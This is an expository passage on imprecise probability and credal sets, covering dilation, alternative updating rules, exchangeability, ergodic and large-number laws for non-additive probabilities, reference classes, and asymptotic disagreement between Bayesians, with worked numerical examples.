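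The member with p = 0.9 gives 0.45 to heads and a win, 0.05 to heads and no win, 0.45 to tails and a win, and 0.05 to tails and no win. The results agree in the first and last cases, whose probabilities add up to 0.5. So if the witness reports agreement, this member's probability for heads becomes 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If the witness reports disagreement, it becomes 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

In general, heads gets probability p after "agree" and 1 − p after "disagree". The agent's credence in heads was exactly 0.5, but after either report it is as imprecise as her credence about the match. It now ranges from 0 to 1, and if p had ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, her credence in heads would have too.

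The same structure is less puzzling in a medical setting. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, imagine two patients, Oreta and Tang, in a clinical trial that randomly assigns one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2, by symmetry. Then Oreta learns that Tang has treatment I. If she knows nothing about which treatment is better, she no longer has any reason for a credence of 1/2, because that precise credence came from the random assignment and she now knows its outcome.

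### When the members disagree about the evidence

Dilation depends on how each member of the set relates the event A to the evidence E. A simple measure is the ratio

S(A, E) = p(A and E) / (p(A) × p(E))

The ratio is 1 if A and E are independent under p, above 1 if E makes A more probable, and below 1 if E makes A less probable. For the member with p = 0.9, heads and agreement have a ratio of 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 1.8. For the member with p = 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. Agreement is therefore strong evidence for heads under the first member and for tails under the second. If the witness reports disagreement, the reverse is true.

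Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that this kind of opposition is necessary for dilation. When an experiment dilates A, any member that ends up with the lowest probability for A must have a ratio below 1 for the observed outcome, and any member that ends up with the highest must have a ratio above 1. If the set is closed and convex, then for each outcome it must also contain a member that treats A and that outcome as independent. In the football case, this is the member with p = 0.5.

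These conditions don't guarantee dilation, since a member can lower its probability for A without falling below the old range. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* gives a condition that is necessary and sufficient for closed, convex sets. Every outcome must lower the probability of A for all the members that end up near the bottom of the new range, and raise it for all those that end up near the top. So dilation can't occur if A and the outcomes are independent under every member. The coin is independent of the match under every member, but not of the agreement.

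### Dilation that grows with the data

Dilation concerns single experiments, but it can persist as evidence accumulates. Robust Bayesian statisticians use sets of priors to check how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior. In *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities* (1994), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman discuss sets whose members diverge with increasing evidence. In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), they show that dilation persists asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models and characterise its rate.

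Tossing a coin of unknown bias can make credences about its bias less precise. An ε-contamination model, which is common in this literature, is a set of priors that each put weight 1 − ε on one chosen distribution and weight ε on any distribution at all. Let the chosen distribution be uniform over the biases, and let ε be 0.1. A statistician plans to toss the coin n times and report the interval that contains the middle 95 per cent of the uniform prior's updated probability. Before the tosses, every prior in the set assigns a probability between 0.855 and 0.955 to this interval containing the true bias, because nine tenths of its weight is on the uniform prior. The table shows approximately how that range changes if 70 per cent of the tosses land heads.

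| Tosses | Interval reported | Lowest probability that it contains the bias | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.691 to 0.709 | 0.39 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6991 to 0.7009 | 0.06 | 0.999 |

The lowest value comes from a member whose free tenth sits entirely on one bias just outside the interval. However many tosses there are, the data are about 15 per cent as probable on that bias as on the best-fitting one. The uniform prior spreads its weight over all the biases, and most of them fit worse and worse as the number of tosses, n, grows, so the data's probability on that prior falls relative to the best fit in proportion to 1/√n. The free tenth therefore ends up with most of the weight, and the lowest probability eventually falls at the same rate, so a hundred times as many tosses divides it by ten. The theorem on uniform merging doesn't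 apply, because this set has infinitely many extreme points and its members assign probability 0 to different events.

This loss of precision affects only claims that become more exact as the data grow. If the share of heads stays at 70 per cent, every member's probability that the bias lies between 0.69 and 0.71 goes to 1. After a million tosses, every member would give at least 0.95 to an interval about twice as wide as the one in the table, and this factor grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. An agent with this set can learn the bias as accurately as she likes, but she has to claim a little less precision than a single prior would allow.

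### Imprecision that moves and imprecision that spreads

Dilation concerns one event, so it doesn't show that the agent has become less certain overall. Stewart and Nielsen measure the spread of a whole set by its diameter, the greatest total variation distance between any two members. In their terms, an experiment distends a set if the diameter grows whichever outcome the agent learns.

Suppose the set in the football case has just two members, p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Before the witness speaks, they agree about the coin but differ by 0.8 about the match, and the diameter is 0.8. After either report, they differ by 0.8 about both the coin and the match, because each now determines the other. The diameter is still 0.8, so the experiment dilates heads but doesn't distend the set.

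The opposite can also happen. Suppose that one of four suspects committed a theft. One member of the agent's set gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The diameter is 0.1. If she learns that the thief is among the first two, the members give the first suspect 1/3 and 1/2, and the diameter rises to 0.167. If she learns that the thief is among the last two, they give the third suspect 1/7 and 1/4, and the diameter rises to 0.107. Conditioning removes much of the probability on which the members agreed, which magnifies the remaining difference between them. Yet Stewart and Nielsen show that no experiment on these four possibilities dilates any event for this set.

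"Distention for Sets of Probabilities" argues that distention, not dilation, is the proper short-run opposite of merging, since Blackwell and Dubins measured agreement by total variation distance. This is right as far as the theorems go. But an agent who has to bet on the coin cares about heads. If her credence in heads becomes less precise, it doesn't help her that she was already just as imprecise about a proposition she wasn't betting on.

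### What conditioning cannot promise

The reverse of dilation would be an experiment that is sure to narrow a range. The coin with three priors has already shown why conditioning can't guarantee this in general. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* proves that if the range includes its end points, no experiment is sure to produce a new range that lies inside the old one with even one end moved inward.

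This is compatible with credences that converge to 0 or 1. Ann's and Bob's credences in the biased coin were 0.01 and 0.99. Each gives probability 1 to both credences ending up close to 1 or both close to 0 after enough tosses, so the agent whose set contains them can expect its range to shrink to a width near 0. But the new range will then lie above 0.99 or below 0.01. Conditioning can't guarantee that the range narrows inside its old limits.

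The same obstacle arises when people learn from one another. In a model by the economist Robert Aumann, the members of a group take turns announcing their credences in an event and condition on what they hear. They reach a consensus after finitely many rounds, but the consensus cannot always lie strictly between their original opinions. People who average each other's opinions stay inside the original range, but they aren't conditioning on what they hear.

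The one exception is an exotic case in which the range has no end points and the experiment has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the members give A every probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Then each outcome might bring all the members to a single value inside the range. For an outcome that brings them all to 0.55, the member that started at 0.5 must make the outcome 1.22 times as likely if A is true as if A is false, while for the member that started at 0.58 the ratio must be only 0.89. The example works only if the members' likelihoods differ in exactly the way that cancels the differences in their starting probabilities. The range can't include 0.6 itself, because every outcome would then have to lower that member's probability for A, which is impossible.

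### Other rules, other losses

An agent who dislikes dilation could stop conditioning every member. Gong and Meng compare that rule with Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, which come from the theory of belief functions, a way of assigning probability to sets of possibilities. Conditioning every member on the evidence E makes the highest value of A the largest ratio p(A and E) / p(E). Dempster's rule sets the highest value of A at the largest p(A and E) divided by the largest p(E), even if these come from different members. The geometric rule sets the lowest value of A at the smallest p(A and E) divided by the smallest p(E). Under both rules, the other end of the range is 1 minus the same ratio calculated for "not A".

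Gong and Meng apply the rules to an old puzzle. Three prisoners know that one of them, chosen at random, will be paroled. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will not be paroled, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and A doesn't know the probability q that he would choose B. The probability that the guard names B is then (1 + q)/3, and the probability that he names B and A is paroled is q/3. The three rules give different results.

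| Rule | A's credence in parole before | After "B" | After "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning every member | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning dilates A's credence. The other two rules keep it precise but move it in the same direction whatever the guard says, which exposes A to the kind of sure loss that the doctor who used a cut-off faced.

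Dempster's rule and the geometric rule each in effect give the result for a particular kind of guard, and the kind depends on his answer. When he says "B", Dempster's rule gives the result for a guard who always names B when he can, but if he had said "C", it would have given the result for one who always names C when he can. The geometric rule gives the result for a guard who names the prisoner he just named only when he has to. Only conditioning treats the guard's habits as unknown both before and after he answers.

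Dempster's rule can also make a credence precise when the evidence doesn't justify it. In an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, an agent has no idea whether a boxer or a wrestler will win a fight. She tosses a fair coin, and her set includes every way in which the toss and the fight might be related. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Conditioning every member leaves the agent's credence in the boxer at 0 to 1 and dilates her credence in heads to the same range. Dempster's rule leaves heads at 0.5 and gives the boxer exactly 0.5, even though the toss gives her no information about the fight. The boxer gets 0.5 because the highest probability of heads together with a boxer's win is 1/2 and the highest probability of agreement is 1. The rule would also have given him 0.5 if the witness had reported disagreement.

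Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can resolve what the model leaves unspecified, and that choosing among rules requires judgement. They also show that the geometric rule, like conditioning, cannot learn without prior information, however strong the data. Conditioning does better on this point because its wide range accurately represents the agent's ignorance of the guard, while the two precise answers depend on an assumption about him that she would have reversed if he had said something else.

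### Should the agent refuse to listen?

Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single probability function who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before making a decision. She can always ignore what she learns, and sometimes it will lead her to a better choice. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with this result.

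In the football case with p between 0.4 and 0.6, suppose the agent is offered a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She is cautious and buys only if the expected gain is positive on every member of her set. Before the witness speaks, the expected gain is 0.05 on every member, so she would buy the ticket. After either report, her credence in heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and she declines because the lowest member gives an expected loss of 0.05. She can foresee this, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.05 not to hear the witness. The statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld call such a payment negative tuition.

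Paying it isn't the best choice according to any single member of her set. If p = 0.4, heads has probability 0.4 after "agree" and 0.6 after "disagree", so the best plan is to decline the ticket after "agree" and buy it after "disagree". The expected gain is 0.075, compared with 0.05 without the report. If p = 0.6, the opposite plan has the same expected gain. Good's theorem holds for each member, and the loss comes from the cautious rule, which requires the members to agree after the report. If she could commit beforehand to buying the ticket whatever she heard, the expected gain would again be 0.05 for every member, but she would then have to go through with a purchase that she would decline under her own rule. So dilation alone doesn't make information harmful, but anyone with imprecise credences needs a rule for choosing, and cautious rules of this kind do make it harmful.

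Roger White's objection, as Pedersen and Wheeler report it, is about belief instead of choice. The agent knows nothing about the team, so she seems to learn nothing about a fair coin from hearing that it matched the team's result, and her credence in heads should stay at 0.5. But once she knows that the results match, she must have the same credence in heads and G, because they are either both true or both false. The report tells her nothing about G either, so White concludes that her credence in G must have been 0.5 from the start and that the imprecise credence was a mistake.

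Joyce replies that the report is highly relevant to the coin even for someone entirely ignorant of G. An agent may be unable to learn about one event from another because the two are independent or because she doesn't know how they interact, and White treats the second case as the first. For every member of the credal set with p other than 0.5, the report is evidence about heads, but it raises the probability of heads for some members and lowers it for others.

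Pedersen and Wheeler think each side is partly right. Several notions of independence that are equivalent for a single probability function are not equivalent for a set of them. For example, learning about one event can leave the agent's range for another unchanged even if the two are not independent under every function in the set. They distinguish proper dilation, in which the set correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are related, from improper dilation, in which it leaves out something she knows. If she knows that the report is irrelevant to her estimate of the coin, her range should not widen. They say that a consistent model can represent both Joyce's and White's intuitions, though they don't insist that it is the right one for this case.

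It is hard to see how the override could work by conditioning alone. Suppose a member gives heads 0.5 before the report and after either report. Then it must give heads with G exactly half the probability of agreement, and tails with G exactly half the probability of disagreement, so its probability for G is 0.5. An agent who conditions every member and keeps heads at 0.5 therefore has to give up her imprecision about G, as White said. Kyburg's preference for narrower intervals keeps heads at 0.5 without requiring that, but only because his theory doesn't rely on conditioning. Joyce has a better defence, that the evidence calls for the widening.

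In *Dilation and Informativeness*, Bradley examines the complaint that dilation leaves the agent less informed, and finds that it fails under several precise definitions of "informed." One common measure is entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to settle a question. For a member with p = 0.5, the coin and the match together start with two bits of uncertainty. After the witness's report, one bit remains, since either result now gives the other. Every other member also loses exactly one bit. So the agent has learned something about the pair of results under every member of her set, though the range for heads alone doesn't show it. Bradley also cites his 2014 argument with Katie Steele that the alternatives to dilation are no better, which fits the sure losses in the prisoner's case.

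White could still object that the agent knows she will soon have a credence of 0 to 1 in heads, so it is odd that she doesn't adopt it now. But the two possible future states differ, although they have the same range. After "agree", the member with p = 0.9 gives heads 0.9, and after "disagree" it gives 0.1. Each member's credence in heads still averages 0.5 over the two reports. The agent could predict her future opinion only if the range were her whole opinion.

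### What later evidence about G does

Suppose the agent's credence in G ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the witness reports agreement. She then reads a newspaper report that is ten times as likely if the team won as if it lost. The lower end of her range for G rises to 0.870 and the upper end to 0.938. Since heads and G now have the same credence, her range for heads also becomes 0.870 to 0.938. If she had read the newspaper first, her credence in heads would have stayed at exactly 0.5 until the witness spoke, and then changed to the same range.

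If she only cares about the coin, neither piece of evidence helps her alone, because the newspaper doesn't bear on it and the witness's report only widens her credence. Together they move her credence from 0.5 to about 0.9. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* raises the possibility of deliberately forgetting an experiment that dilates a credence. Forgetting the witness's report would restore her credence of 0.5, but it would also make the newspaper useless to her. Similarly, a patient can learn something about her prospects from later studies of two treatments only if she remembers which one she received.

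How long the dilation lasts depends on what she thought about G. If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a few more reports like the first would leave her nearly certain about the coin. If p can take every value strictly between 0 and 1, her credence in heads will have the same belief inertia as her credence about the match, and only evidence that settles who won or how the coin landed will make it precise again.

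## What must repeated observations have in common before they sharpen beliefs?

A few newspaper reports could settle who won the match because they all concerned the same match. Coin tosses are separate events, and the probability axioms alone don't make the result of one toss relevant to another. An agent can learn about the next toss from earlier ones only if she thinks the tosses have something in common. The earlier examples with Beta priors include this assumption, since every toss in them has the same unknown bias.

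### Exchangeability and the unknown chance

Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a judgement that sounds much weaker has the same effect. A probability function is exchangeable if changing the order of the results never changes their joint probability, so that heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti's theorem concerns an endless sequence of tosses. It states that a function P is exchangeable if and only if there is a distribution μ over the possible biases such that, for every record with h heads in n tosses,

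P(record) = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n − h) dμ(p)

This μ is unique. An agent with exchangeable credences bets as if someone had drawn a coin from a bag whose mix of biases is μ and would toss it forever, even if she doesn't believe in chances. If μ is Beta(1,1), for example, she assigns a probability of 1/1,320 to each of the 120 orders in which ten tosses can produce seven heads.

She therefore learns from the tosses. Bayes' rule shifts μ towards the biases that fit the record, and she is certain in advance that the share of heads will converge and that her credence in heads will approach it. The theorem also excludes anti-inductive priors, such as the one that gave 0.49 each to heads-tails and tails-heads. That prior is exchangeable over two tosses, but it can't be extended to an exchangeable prior over an endless sequence, because no mixture of biases makes one head and one tail so probable.

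Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, prove a similar theorem for credal sets whose members are all exchangeable. An agent with such a set has a set of distributions over the coin's bias instead of a single distribution. She may be very unsure what the bias is, but she is certain that it is the same on every toss. This still doesn't guarantee that she learns, since the set of all Beta priors meets the condition and is inert.

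### When the order matters

Rainy days come in runs, so a weather forecaster would not treat their order as irrelevant. She might accept a weaker condition, stationarity, on which any pattern of results has the same probability whichever day it begins. Suppose each day has a 0.8 probability of having the same weather as the day before. The sequence rain, rain, dry, dry then has a probability of 0.064, and rain, dry, rain, dry has a probability of only 0.004, but each probability is the same whether the sequence begins in March or October.

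According to the ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, the share of days on which a pattern occurs in a stationary process converges with probability 1. If the process is also ergodic, which roughly means that a sequence cannot stay forever in one of several separate regimes, the share converges to the pattern's probability. The forecaster can therefore learn by counting that half of all days are rainy and that four in five rainy days are followed by another. She learns more slowly than she would from independent days because neighbouring days tend to be alike. A thousand of them fix the share of rainy days only about as accurately as 250 independent days would.

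If the process is not ergodic, the share still settles, but on a value that depends on the regime. The simplest example is a coin of unknown bias drawn from a bag, where each possible bias is a regime. Tossing the coin repeatedly reveals its bias, which is enough to predict how often it will land heads but not how often the next coin from the bag will.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015) extend the ergodic theorem to lower probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of a credal set assigns to it. Averages still converge if the lower probability of a pattern doesn't depend on when the pattern begins and the members of the set don't vary too much.

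### A new chance at every toss

Now suppose each toss uses a different coin. The agent knows that each coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and that the coins are unrelated. She has no reason to distinguish between them, but also no reason to think they are alike.

*IID* (Epstein and Schneider 2003) models this agent, changing the usual meaning of the abbreviation, "independent and identically distributed", to "independently and indistinguishably distributed". Her credal set contains every probability function that, after any record, gives heads on the next toss a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. One member always gives 0.4, another always gives 0.6, and a third gives 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Conditioning a member on a record produces a function that obeys the same limits, and every value within the limits remains available. Her credence in heads on the next toss therefore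 stays at 0.4 to 0.6 forever, even after a thousand heads in a row, a record to which no member gave a probability above about 10^(−222).

A precise Bayesian who is certain that every coin is fair doesn't learn from the tosses either, but for a different reason. Epstein and Schneider point out that the Bayesian thinks there is nothing left to learn, while their agent doesn't understand how the coins differ well enough to form a theory about it.

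The difference affects how she values bets. Suppose she values a bet at its lowest expected value across her set. A ticket that pays 1 if the first two tosses land heads-tails is worth 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, to her, and so is a ticket on tails-heads. A ticket that pays 0.5 on either result is worth 0.20, because the coins that make heads-tails least likely are not the ones that make tails-heads least likely. If she were certain that all the tosses shared one chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the two results would be equally probable under every member of her set, and all three tickets would be worth 0.24.

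She also can't expect the share of heads to settle. Suppose the first 10 coins each have a 0.4 chance of heads, the next 90 a 0.6 chance, the next 900 a 0.4 chance again, and so on.

| Tosses so far | Chance of heads in the latest block | Expected share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.580 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.418 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.582 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.418 |

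The share keeps swinging between about 0.418 and 0.582. Making each block a large enough multiple of the one before would bring the swings as close to 0.4 and 0.6 as we like.

Marinacci (1999), in *Limit laws for non-additive probabilities and their frequentist interpretation*, proved a law of large numbers for imprecise beliefs, in which the long-run average need not converge but ends up between a lower and an upper expected value. Epstein and Schneider prove a version for their own model. Every member of the set gives probability 1 to the share of heads ending up between 0.4 and 0.6. The lower bound holds because every member gives heads at least a 0.4 chance at every toss, so the long-run share of heads can't be lower under it than under the member that always gives 0.4. No narrower interval would do, since one member gives probability 1 to the share settling at 0.4 and another gives probability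 1 to its settling at 0.6.

*The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (Zhang 2026) weakens the assumptions and shows that, under one notion of independence, the average has upper probability 1 of returning again and again to every value in the interval. The agent therefore can't rule out that the average will wander across the whole interval forever, though she isn't certain that it will.

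These swings are possible even though the lower probabilities in her set don't depend on when a pattern begins. The set is too varied for the ergodic theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues to apply. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply either, because the member that always gives 0.4 and the member that always gives 0.6 allow the same finite records, but each gives probability 0 to the long-run share to which the other gives probability 1. Epstein and Schneider add that no single probability function gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some member of this set.

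The agent doesn't believe in a single chance, and symmetry alone doesn't supply that belief. *Laws of large numbers for non-additive probabilities* proves that when beliefs are imprecise, exchangeability doesn't ensure that averages converge to a constant. They do converge if all the observations come from one true distribution. Bayesians often describe exchangeability as a weak assumption, and Epstein and Seo agree that it is weak as a statement about the evidence. But combined with a single probability function, it amounts to complete confidence that the tosses are alike, far more than an absence of known differences can justify.

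Epstein and Seo also treat a case in between, in which different people toss the same coin. The agent understands how the coin's fixed bias affects the result, but not how each person's technique does. Repeated tosses sharpen her beliefs only about the bias, which all the tosses share. Suppose she thinks that technique can move the chance of heads by up to 0.05 either way. She may eventually become certain that the bias is 0.7, but her credence in heads on the next toss will then range from 0.65 to 0.75, and more tosses won't narrow that range.

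### Can the tosses reveal how much the chances vary?

If the agent's range depends on whether the chances vary, it would help if the observations showed whether they do. Cattaneo (2017) examines this question in *Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities*, using bags of black and white marbles. A probability of 0.4 to 0.6 for black can mean that all the draws come from one bag whose proportion of black marbles is somewhere in that range, or that each draw comes from a new bag whose proportion is in that range. He attributes the distinction to Walley and Fine's *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982), which tried to define imprecise probabilities by frequencies instead of degrees of belief.

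Walley and Fine look for instability. They estimate the lower probability of an event as the lowest value that its running share has reached since some earlier point, which moves later as the data grow. In the example with blocks, taking the lowest and highest shares between toss 316 and toss 100,000 gives about 0.42 and 0.58. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), this works in the sense that the lower probability that the estimate misses becomes negligible compared with the lower probability that it succeeds. This guarantee is much weaker than a high probability of success. Cozman and Chrisman (1997), in *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data*, likewise argue that observable features of a sequence can show that it comes from a set of distributions rather than just one.

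But variation in the chances can't always be detected. Suppose that before each toss someone picks at random between a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.6 chance. Every record is as probable as it would be with a single fair coin, so no amount of data could distinguish the two arrangements. An agent who assumes a single chance will end up with a credence near 0.5. This does no harm if nobody knows which coin comes next. But if someone who does know sells tickets that pay 1 on heads, he can offer them at 0.50 only before tosses of the 0.4 coin, and she will lose 0.10 a ticket on average. An agent who kept her range of 0.4 to 0.6, and bought only when every probability in it gave a positive expected gain, would refuse.

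Cattaneo proves that this limitation is general. Suppose an agent wants to identify an interval of chances to any desired accuracy, from a number of draws that depends only on the interval and that accuracy. She can do so only if she already knows that the interval belongs to a list of intervals that don't overlap. If the only candidates are 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.9, a long-run share of 0.55 points to the middle one. If 0.5 to 0.7 is also a candidate, that share fits both it and the middle interval, and the interval from 0 to 1 fits every possible record. Nor can she estimate the lowest and highest chances among the tosses she has seen, unless she knows beforehand that all the chances are equal.

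This challenges Epstein and Seo's claim that their agent becomes certain of one interval. She does so by updating a single probability distribution over the intervals, much as an ordinary Bayesian would. But to update, she needs a figure for how probable each interval makes a given record. The interval alone doesn't provide one, so she must choose it, and some of her final certainty comes from that choice.

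Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, do not assume that chances exist. They start from an infinite sequence of results and define its probabilities as all the values to which the running relative frequencies keep returning. The sequence has an ordinary probability if the frequencies converge and a set of probabilities if they don't. In the second case, the natural frequentist definition of conditional probability agrees with conditioning every member of the set. Convergence is an idealisation, since no finite record could refute it, and Fröhlich and colleagues cite evidence of phenomena whose frequencies keep fluctuating over very long periods. Their theory explains what a set of probabilities could be in the world, but it doesn't help someone who has to bet on the next toss, because nobody can observe the limit.

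### A coin that drifts

A coin might also change gradually, for example because it wears down with use. Old tosses are then worse evidence about its present bias than recent ones. A simple remedy is to count each new toss fully and reduce the weight of every earlier one by 1 per cent at each step. After n tosses, their total weight is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(n−1) = 100 × (1 − 0.99^n)

The total weight never exceeds 100, however long the agent watches. If she uses Walley's model with priors worth two tosses, the width of her credence in heads is 2 / (total weight + 2).

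| Tosses | Total weight after discounting | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 0.020 |

The width never falls below 2/102, or about 0.02, whereas without discounting it would shrink towards 0. With a discount of 10 per cent, the total weight never exceeds 10, so the width never falls below about 0.167.

These floors exist only because the agent does not discount the weight of her priors. If she also discounted that weight by 1 per cent a step, her width would be less than one in a million after a thousand tosses, but she would not know the coin's bias any better. The discounted share of heads rests on about a hundred tosses, so even if the bias stayed at 0.7, her estimate would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Even a width of 0.02 understates how far off she may be.

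Drift creates uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself make credences imprecise, because an agent with a single prior over the ways the bias might move has a precise credence in heads at every stage. If the drift follows a steady law, such as random steps of a constant typical size, the tosses have that law in common even though the chance of heads changes. She may then be able to learn the step size from the record and choose her discount accordingly. If she has no idea how the coin changes, she has to choose the discount without evidence, as Walley's agent chose the weight of her priors.

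### Learning part of a law

So far the agent has either assumed that one complete law governs the observations or had no way to get beyond her range. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proves that she can also learn laws that only partly constrain the observations. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability functions over infinite sequences. For example, a model might require only that every toss has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Kosoy's main example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every second digit repeats the one before, while the other digits follow no known rule. Another example is a noisy sensor that outputs one of three readings at random 30 per cent of the time, so that each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1.

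Given a finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models, the theorem guarantees that there is a forecasting method that converges to any model on the list that contains the process generating the data. That is, with probability 1, the distance between the forecast and that model, updated on the data so far, goes to 0. In the sequence of repeated digits, the probability that the method gives to each repetition approaches 1. The theorem guarantees nothing about its forecasts for the other digits.

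The method resembles a betting market. The forecast sets the prices, and for each model some gamblers make bets that are profitable if the model is true and the prices disagree with it. If heads always has a chance of at least 0.4 under a model and the forecast is 0.3, a gambler buys tickets on heads at 0.3 and expects to gain at least 0.1 on each. Kosoy shows that prices can always be chosen so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which keeps each gambler's profit bounded. If the model is true, the forecast therefore can't keep disagreeing with it by any fixed margin, because the gambler's profits would grow without limit.

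This works even if an adversary picks the process from within the model after seeing the forecasts. Several models can be true at once. If every chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and also between 0.5 and 0.7, forecasts for the next toss will approach the range from 0.5 to 0.6.

Kosoy compares the result to Blackwell and Dubins's merging of opinions, but it differs in two ways. It uses a measure of distance that is weaker than total variation and can discount differences about the distant future, and the agent must decide beforehand how far ahead she wants reliable forecasts. It also guarantees convergence to a set, not to a point. If all she knows is that every chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the forecast for the next toss may be 0.43 today and 0.58 tomorrow, and the data need not justify either figure. Each forecast is a single probability function, but its exact position inside the true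 model comes from the method. A credal set based only on what she had learned about the next toss would still range from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the learning had succeeded.

### Cases that happen once

Many decisions concern events that will happen only once, such as the effect of a policy on a particular country. Richard von Mises, a founder of the frequentist theory, thought it meaningless to speak of the probability of a single event except as a member of a larger class of events, now usually called a reference class. An agent who wants to use frequencies therefore has to choose the class.

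Epstein and Seo use research on economic growth as their example, with each country as one observation. They quote the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who call the assumption that one statistical model fits all countries "a major source of skepticism" about this research. A researcher who can name a difference between countries can test whether it matters and correct for it. But theories of growth are so open-ended that she can't list all the differences that might matter.

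Suppose a small country that exports oil is considering a reform. Ten small countries without oil have tried it, and three of them grew faster afterwards. Ten large oil exporters have tried it, and eight grew faster. No small oil exporter has tried it. Under Walley's model with priors worth two observations, the reform's probability of success is 0.25 to 0.42 based on the small countries and 0.67 to 0.83 based on the large oil exporters. If an agent regards either class as a possible guide, her credence ranges over both, from 0.25 to 0.83.

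Suppose ten times as many countries try the reform, with the same rates of success. The two ranges shrink to 0.29 to 0.31 and 0.78 to 0.80. But her credence still runs from 0.29 to 0.80, and no number of further cases from the two classes will bring its width below 0.5. The data show clearly that the two kinds of country differ, but not which kind a small oil exporter resembles, or whether it resembles either. A narrower class would describe the country better but contain fewer cases. The class that matches the country in every respect contains only the country itself, which provides no evidence until its government has tried the reform.

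## What happens when the meaning of the evidence is itself uncertain?

An agent can have thousands of relevant observations and still not know what they show. Suppose many small trials have tested a drug, and 75 per cent of them report that it works. This is strong evidence if trials of useless drugs mostly report failure, but weak evidence if researchers tend to publish only their successes, because a useless drug could then have much the same record. Ann and Bob came to agree about their coin because they agreed from the start how likely each possible coin was to land heads. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study what happens without that agreement.

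### A million signals, one piece of evidence

Their simplest model has two possible states, A and B, and a long series of signals, each pointing to one state or the other. Here A means the drug works, and the signals are trial reports. Each person has a prior credence π in A and is unsure how often reports are positive in each state. Let f_A(p) be the density a person gives to a long-run share p of positive reports if the drug works, and f_B(p) the density if it doesn't.

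Gina and Hal both start with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works. Both expect mostly positive reports if it works, with f_A(p) = 3p². Gina expects the mirror image if the drug is useless, so her f_B(p) is 3(1 − p)². Hal suspects that failures often go unpublished, so he expects a useless drug to get about as many positive reports as negative ones, and his f_B(p) is 6p(1 − p).

If n trials produce k positive reports, the probability that a person gives to this record if the drug works is

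∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) f_A(p) dp

As n grows, p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) becomes negligible except where p is very close to the observed share, ρ. The integral is then almost exactly f_A(ρ) times a number that depends only on n and k. The same number appears in the probability of the record if the drug is useless, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the two. The credence that the drug works therefore tends to

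1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × R), where R = f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)

Chance variation between trials has no effect in the limit. However many trials there are, they amount to a single observation, the share ρ. R measures how plausible the person finds that share if the drug is useless, compared with if it works.

At a share of 0.75, Gina's densities are 0.1875 and 1.6875, so R is 1/9 and her credence tends to 0.9. Hal's are 1.125 and 1.6875, so R is 2/3 and his credence tends to 0.6.

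| Trials | Positive | Gina: drug works | Hal: drug works | Gina: next trial positive | Hal: next trial positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.866 | 0.586 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 0.899 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If an agent's credal set contains both priors, her credence that the drug works starts at exactly 0.5, but the trials make it imprecise. It ends up ranging from 0.6 to 0.9, and further trials won't narrow it. She is effectively sharp about a ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the drug works, but she will never be so about one that costs 0.75. If 60 per cent of the reports had been positive, Gina's credence would have risen to 0.69 and Hal's would have fallen to 0.43.

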